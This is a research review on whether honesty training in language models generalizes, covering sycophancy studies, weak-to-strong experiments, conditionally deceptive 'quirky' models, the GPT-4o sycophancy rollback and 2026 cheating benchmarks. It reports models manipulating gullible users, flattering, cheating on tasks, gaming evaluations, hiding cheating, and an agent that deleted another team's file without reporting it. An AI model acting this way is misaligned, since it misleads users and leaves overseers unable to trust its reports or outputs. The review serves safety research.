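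Ordinary tests did not detect the targeting. After training with 2 percent gullible users, the model scored about the same as before on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark, none of which contained the cue. Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably reveal the targeting either. When given a private scratchpad, models showed some signs of deliberate manipulation, but they mostly wrote reasoning that justified whatever training had rewarded. A model may therefore follow a conditional policy without ever explicitly thinking "this person won't check".

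The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and the notes stated their character more openly than most real conversations would. Paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. The cue in the study was also who gave the rating, not whether anyone could check the answer. The late version of o3 responded to a third cue, since it mostly kept its promises only when it believed its grader rewarded honesty.

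More recent research involves real people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how much it changed what people believed and did, since a model could attempt manipulation often but rarely succeed. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) covers how to measure and detect manipulation that targets a user's vulnerabilities.

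### A grid with one empty cell

In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed a way to test whether honesty itself carries over to unchecked questions, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. The model in the proposal has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Researchers ask it questions in English about French sentences and train it to answer well on grammar and definitions, which people who don't speak French can look up. Bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone.

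| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model gives plausible answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model gives accurate answers | Yes | Yes | ? |

The top row shows how this test differs from most research on generalization. The model must have some information about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word, so a bad answer would mean that it failed to report that information.

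Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not be enough, and added the middle row to improve the odds. Someone who speaks no French can still tell that "*en colère* means angry" doesn't answer the question of whether the author is angry or sad. Penalizing answers like that leaves models that either tell the truth or make things up convincingly. Since the model already has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about tone might be the easiest thing to learn. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 percent.

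A commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80 percent. On this view, training for plausibility mostly produces plausible answers, and could hide the problem without solving it. Complete honesty fits the training data, but so does every degree of coherent inaccuracy. Christiano replied that coherent inaccuracy is hard, since a model has to understand what people mean by the words before it can keep a false account consistent. With enough checks, few policies besides telling the truth might pass. The vault example partly supports the commenter, because a single false story, that the diamond never left, passed every check with no effort. But tone is connected to many more things a rater can look up than a hidden theft is.

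Christiano also expected a positive result to be easier to get with French than in the cases that matter, because honest explanations of French sentences are common in models' training text and convincing nonsense about them is not. Questions about a game such as Go or StarCraft would be a better test if the model had never read any commentary on the game. Similarly, the proposal uses three to five categories instead of a thousand because in practice there are only a few big jumps in difficulty, such as from questions people answer quickly to those that need careful thought, and from there to questions people never get right.

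### Do strong students copy weak supervisors?

The best-known experiment in this area replaces the human rater with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. A second copy of the strong model, trained on correct labels, showed what it was capable of. Their measure is

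performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that only copied its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of it. On the task closest to training a reward model, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

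The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 85. The student can agree with at most 70 right labels, so it must have copied at least 15 of the 30 wrong ones.

Copying also increased with training. When the student was far stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered an extra 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. This resembles the toy models of reinforcement learning, in which longer training shifted the result from the correct answer to the persuasive one. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*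 (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is. These bounds also imply that the student should not train for too long on the supervisor's labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to imitate. Burns and colleagues strengthened this tendency by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the term raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It did not help everywhere, and it slightly hurt performance when student and supervisor were close in ability.

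This apparent benefit for honesty may depend on the errors being hard to predict. Burns and colleagues tested that by changing how the errors arose.

| Source of the supervisor's errors | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Supervisor uses only some of the features the student has, so the student can reproduce its answers | Hardly better than the supervisor |
| Random changes to correct labels, with the same accuracy | Much better than the supervisor |
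| Both | Removes the random errors and keeps the others |
| Supervisor's answer written into the question | Recovers about 0.2% of the gap |

For the last row, they added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's opinion and asking what the student thought. The student repeated the opinion, which was now enough to match every label. It had recovered around 20 percent of the gap on the same tasks without the added sentence. With the sentence added, the confidence term raised recovery to only about 5 percent on average, compared with about 80 percent on the original tasks.

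A large model can probably learn to predict human raters' errors more easily than a small model's, but less easily than it can repeat an opinion written into the question. Pretraining doesn't teach it to predict a smaller model's mistakes, but it does include a great deal of human writing, from which the model learns what people believe and where they go wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may therefore copy human errors more readily, and that their own results may be too optimistic. They suggest checking with real people, for instance by having third-graders supervise a strong model.

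A student model's outputs can also differ from what it represents internally. On a subset of the language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels were 72 percent accurate on the original model. Probes on the same model after it had trained on weak labels were 78 percent accurate, compared with 82 percent for a model trained fully on correct labels. Training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, even though the model also learned some of the flaws.

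### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers can avoid teaching errors by labeling only what they are sure of. This is the naive strategy from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and on ordinary tests it works well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models correct answers to easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They compared the results with those of models given hard examples and models given none:

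supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

The questions ranged from third-grade science to college physics, and included trivia and arithmetic word problems. The researchers measured difficulty in seven ways, including grade level, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. Training on easy examples usually recovered 70 to 100 percent of the gap in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It could even beat training on hard examples when the hard ones took more effort to collect or had more labeling errors. The advantage may begin to shrink when the training questions are much easier than the test questions.

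In many of these tests, the "training" was ten or fewer solved examples placed in the prompt. Ten questions about third-grade science can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, in a way that doesn't depend on how hard the questions are.

The result is weaker evidence for honesty than for competence. The answers to college questions are in textbooks, so a model that gave the answers that informed people believe would score as well as an honest one. The truth probe results have the same limitation.

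Results on chess are less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles rated as easy for people and tested them on much harder ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. All the training labels were correct, so the failure did not come from copying errors in them. However, the ratings measure difficulty for people, and a puzzle that is easy for a person may be hard for a model.

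### Right for Alice and wrong for Bob

Researchers can study a conditional policy directly by training a model to follow one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, the Bob answer treats a sum as true if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78. On questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the Bob answer depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". They trained 96 such models, from eight base models and 12 datasets.

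They then tested whether linear probes could find the truth inside the models. They trained the probes only on easy questions in Alice's contexts and applied them to hard questions in Bob's, where the model's own output was unreliable. The best probe recovered 75 percent of the difference between untruthful and truthful performance, and 89 percent when Bob's questions were no harder than the training questions. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers were less predictable. The models therefore still represented the right answer in Bob's contexts, even though they had learned to give a different one.

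Success varied a lot by subject. The same probe recovered 92 percent of the gap on one dataset and 40 percent on a set of science questions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent on average when applied to Alice's easy questions first, but only 15 percent when applied to all the examples at once, as its inventors intended.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual cases without identifying the right answer. They recorded the outputs of the probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions and compared other cases against them. Given one of Bob's hard questions and one of Alice's, the detector rated Bob's as more unusual 95 percent of the time. Developers could use a detector like this to find the questions on which a model has switched to persuasion, even if they don't know the answers themselves.

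The design makes this easier than it might be in practice. Each model had to answer correctly for Alice in the same training run, so training rewarded it for continuing to compute the truth. Training provides no such reward to a model that learns to persuade on questions nobody ever checks. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried on their approval-trained model mostly failed.

Models that were never trained on Alice and Bob also change their answers with the context. Anthropic built 12 kinds of situation that put honesty in tension with another goal, and collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models. Some models contradicted facts they had stated correctly when asked neutrally, or denied abilities they had.

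### Does rewarding honesty in one place spread it?

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest evidence that such generalization can happen, in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. The researchers, at OpenAI, wrote conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas, each conversation with its own grading criteria. In one, a user can't find a study that the assistant supposedly cited earlier and asks about it. A good answer retracts the claim and adds no invented citations. The researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations, then compared that model with one that had the same amount of training on only the usual data.

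The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 tests that the team had not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. It improved on the MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues and on tests of sycophancy and deception.

In a harder test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, though the added data included no coding tasks.

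The most informative comparison used the same multi-subject conversations with a different reward. When graders scored them for general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. With the original reward, it improved significantly on seven. Training on hard cases was therefore not enough unless graders rewarded honest handling of them.

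Other explanations account for part of the effect. The trained model refused in 23.9 percent of its responses on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the other model. But on questions that both models answered, it still did better in 19 of 20 tests. The trained model might also have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the tests used real conversations, which are harder to recognize, and it did better on 14 of those. Its average gain on the real-conversation tests was only 3.6 points, so some of the larger overall gain may come from artificial test questions.

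All of these grading criteria describe things a grader can see in the text, such as a retraction or a stated doubt, so a model could satisfy many of them by sounding careful. A model could also learn to be honest only where a grader might have criteria. Every test in the study is such a case, so the results would look the same as if the model had learned to be honest everywhere.

Smaller experiments suggest that honesty training generalizes better when the reward tracks what the model believes. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit false answers when asked about them afterwards, which made them more honest in other settings too. On hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, most of this wider improvement disappeared when the true answers determined what it should admit, but much of it returned when the model's own beliefs did. Training a model to call its sincere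 answers false does not teach it to report what it believes, even if every label is correct. The benefit also largely disappeared when the model was trained to admit mistakes that researchers had placed in the conversation and that it would not have made itself.

Labeling answers correctly therefore isn't the same as rewarding honesty. The forum post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* found no sign that training on true labels made models more honest on other subjects. The experiment trained models to guess an author's sex, using true labels in some versions and false ones in others. In one false version, the model's reasoning favored a female author but its final answer was "male". The researchers then tested the models on unrelated subjects, including Chinese state censorship, false premises and sycophancy. Training changed the models' answers in the same way whether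 the labels had been true or false. However, guessing an author's sex is a narrow task, and a model may treat a wrong final answer as an odd rule of the exercise instead of a lie.

### Questions without an answer key

Researchers can score a held-out question only if they know its answer, so the "unchecked" questions in all these experiments are ones that somebody can check. Many come from exams, and the model may have read the right answers during pretraining. Burns and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using image models that had never seen a label. A weak classifier that was right 56.6 percent of the time supervised a stronger model, which reached 64.2 percent. The stronger model reached 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels, so weak supervision closed about 42 percent of the gap between the classifier and that result. But people can name the objects in photographs, so this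 experiment also tested knowledge that people have.

A conditional policy could pass most of these tests. In the example with 100 questions, persuasion was the better strategy only when the chance of a check was below 20 percent, and exam questions look likely to be checked. Developers could instead ask questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as how an experiment now under way will turn out, and score the replies later. The model can't have memorized those answers, but it may recognize that the results will come out. Nothing would signal a coming check on a question such as whether a company's strategy was the best one available, because nobody ever learns the answer.

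## Observations of released models

Released models have gone through the full commercial training that smaller experiments imitate. Researchers have measured how often these models repeat misconceptions, agree with mistaken users and cheat on tasks. If commercial training strongly favored one policy, these rates should move in one direction from each generation to the next, but they have moved in both directions.

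### Size and superstition

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

The best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Within a family of models, the largest were usually the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The scoring favors small models somewhat, because it counts "No comment" as truthful and small models tend to give less informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test.

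When Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. The larger models therefore knew more, even though they also repeated more misconceptions. The likely cause is pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting text from the web, including the misconceptions in it, and larger models do this better. No raters were involved, but the people who wrote that text had a similar effect to raters who make systematic errors.

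The pattern changed when developers changed the training. Newer models from several companies, including OpenAI's WebGPT and InstructGPT, did better on the test, though still much worse than the person. Both OpenAI models were trained with human feedback. Raters can correct misconceptions a model learned from the web, such as the belief that a broken mirror brings bad luck, but only if they don't share them.

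### Size and agreement

Research on sycophancy first found a similar rise with size. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier work by Perez and colleagues (2022), who tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models repeated users' views more often, and RLHF did not reduce this and sometimes increased it. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's PaLM models, where sycophancy increased by 19.8 percent from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0 percent from 62 to 540 billion. However, OpenAI's pretrained models showed almost no sycophancy on a test of this kind, whatever their size.

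Human ratings can't fully explain why models repeat users' opinions. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example tasks and answers rather than human ratings, made the smallest PaLM model repeat users' opinions 26.0 percent more often. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples did not teach the model to distinguish a user's opinion from an instruction.

These questions concerned politics, philosophy and other matters of opinion, so agreement was not necessarily dishonest. A second test used false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models rejected them when asked neutrally, but tended to accept them when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with them.

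Wei and colleagues largely fixed this with brief extra training. They took claims from 17 public datasets, added a user who agreed or disagreed at random, and trained the models to give the correct answer either way. They used only claims that the model already judged correctly, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't learn that it is independent of the user's opinion. The larger models then rejected the false sums almost every time, even though the added data contained no mathematics. The smallest model accepted all of them. On matters of opinion, the models' agreement with the user fell by only 4.7 to 10.0 percent.

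### What raters and reward models preferred

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27 percent when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

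To see whether human preferences could be responsible, the researchers analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They labeled each pair for 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

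In a test on 266 misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but it still scored lower on 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95 percent may therefore reflect a preference for detailed answers over short ones. The sycophantic replies were also unusually persuasive, because another reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

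Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make their judgments more reliable.

Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects. In one test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. The reply that the reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge's choice. A truthful reply was therefore available for about three-quarters of these misconceptions, but in about two-thirds of those cases the reward model scored a sycophantic reply higher. With ordinary prompts, however, best-of-n sampling reduced two kinds of sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude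 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a released model began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had 500 million weekly users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says the updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

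OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

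OpenAI published a fuller account on May 2. It trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

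A small example shows how separate tests could miss this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 0.2 points above an agreeable reply, while users' ratings score the agreeable reply 0.3 points higher. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, agreement earns more when

0.3 × w > 0.2 × (1 − w), or w > 0.4.

Suppose w starts at 0.15 and two changes each raise it by 0.15. Either change alone brings w to 0.30, and honesty still earns more. Both together bring it to 0.45, and agreement earns more.

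OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests of behavior, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new model, but the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied largely on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

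The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions and block releases over behavior problems. Its explanation of the cause is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so the share of the problem due to users' ratings is unknown.

### Users and paid raters

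A user who rates an answer has usually asked the question. If the question contains a mistaken belief, the user may hold that belief and may enjoy hearing that it is right. Users also choose when to leave a rating, so the ratings overrepresent people with strong reactions. A paid rater usually compares two answers under written instructions and has less personal stake in either. But users know what they wanted and may find out whether the advice worked. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

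*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares three datasets of human choices between answers. Chatbot Arena's votes come from its own users, and HH-RLHF's choices come from crowdworkers choosing as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment uses annotators in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

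| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The last row supports the concern about users' votes, since Arena voters strongly favored agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers' preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9. But on contested facts, the crowdworkers favored agreement slightly more than Arena voters did. The datasets contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who rated them.

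In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. A model could still learn from this to agree with users even when they are wrong, because if most users' claims in the data are valid, agreeing with the user earns nearly the same reward as agreeing with what is true.

AI judges can introduce the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to reward sycophancy, then trained a small Llama model with 20 sets of instructions that promoted these values and 20 that promoted their opposites. Inappropriate agreement was 0.34 points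 higher in the first group after 10 steps and 2.95 points higher after 1,000. With values chosen at random, the effect went in either direction.

### Sycophancy and calibration in 2026

Current models differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from five companies 3,298 messages containing doubtful claims, and the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. Rates were highest when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, averaging 34.2 percent, compared with 14.0 percent when the user seemed open to it.

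Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The increase fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though the profiles here were artificial.

Short tests can also make a model look firmer than it is. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026), an AI model played a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested gave in more often as conversations grew longer. When the models' reasoning was visible, it often still contained the correct position while the reply conceded. A rater-pleasing policy would also concede despite having the right answer.

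A single score can be misleading about factual accuracy. Of the two small OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, the newer one gave far fewer wrong answers but scored slightly lower.

There is less evidence on calibration. *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Instruction tuning reduced calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.65 to 0.28. But when given an outside confidence estimate of about 25 percent and asked conversationally how confident it was, the tuned model reported 65 percent on average. It reported the outside estimate when ordered to. The experiment covers one small model on school mathematics, and it measures willingness to accept a hint as much as honesty.

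### Cheating in 2026

Cheating on automated tasks also shows something about what training rewards, though the model exploits a check rather than a person's beliefs. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its cybersecurity tasks had tried it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, based on 475 runs per model. The differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

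The evaluation group METR got a less reassuring result for one of these models using a different set-up. According to Forkast, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. A model's cheating rate therefore depends heavily on the test, and newer models have not always cheated less.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic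 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

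Gemini 4 Neon's average of 8 percent could come from occasional cheating in all 25 scenarios or constant cheating in two of them. Gemini 4 Hydrogen also scored 17.0 percent on Gray Swan's separate test of sycophancy.

An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Seventy percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem with no record of teammates' work, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

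### Why the rates fell where they fell

One explanation is that honesty comes with capability. A model that can solve a problem is less likely to fake a solution, and a model that knows more makes fewer innocent mistakes. But TruthfulQA and the PaLM results show that size alone can make a model repeat more falsehoods or agree with users more often. Two Gemini 4 models from the same month also cheated at very different rates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's conclusion that a model's tendency to cheat depends heavily on its training, including alignment training, as well as on its capability.

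That conclusion also fits a second explanation, that developers trained against the failures they could see. The clearest evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who compared the same models before and after training them on data meant to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI also penalized cheating during training before the sharp improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Capability may still have helped, since the added data did not help the smallest PaLM model on false sums.

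Comparisons between released models can't separate these causes. A new model usually differs from the last in size, data, reward signals and countermeasures, and developers rarely publish versions that differ in only one. If a countermeasure lowers the rate, the test also gives little evidence of which policy training would have found without it.

Developers and models can also learn what tests look like. TruthfulQA's questions have been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on them. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, but a model can still recognize the kind of test. Forkast describes an Apollo Research test in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the evaluation, though in about 70 percent of those samples it was wrong about what the test measured.

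A third explanation is that errors have become harder to see. Public records can't rule this out, because people report only the failures they notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehavior by AI agents and labels 328 of them as sycophancy, but it would miss users who were persuaded of something false and never found out. Asking the models is not a reliable check either. AISI found that they did not reliably admit attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules.

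GPT-4o's flattery came to light within days because it was obvious, but wrong answers can be harder to notice. Suppose an older model gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and users notice 60 of them, while its successor gives 80 and users notice 20. Complaints would fall by two-thirds, although wrong answers fell by only a fifth. The available data on released models do not show how often complaints fall faster than errors.
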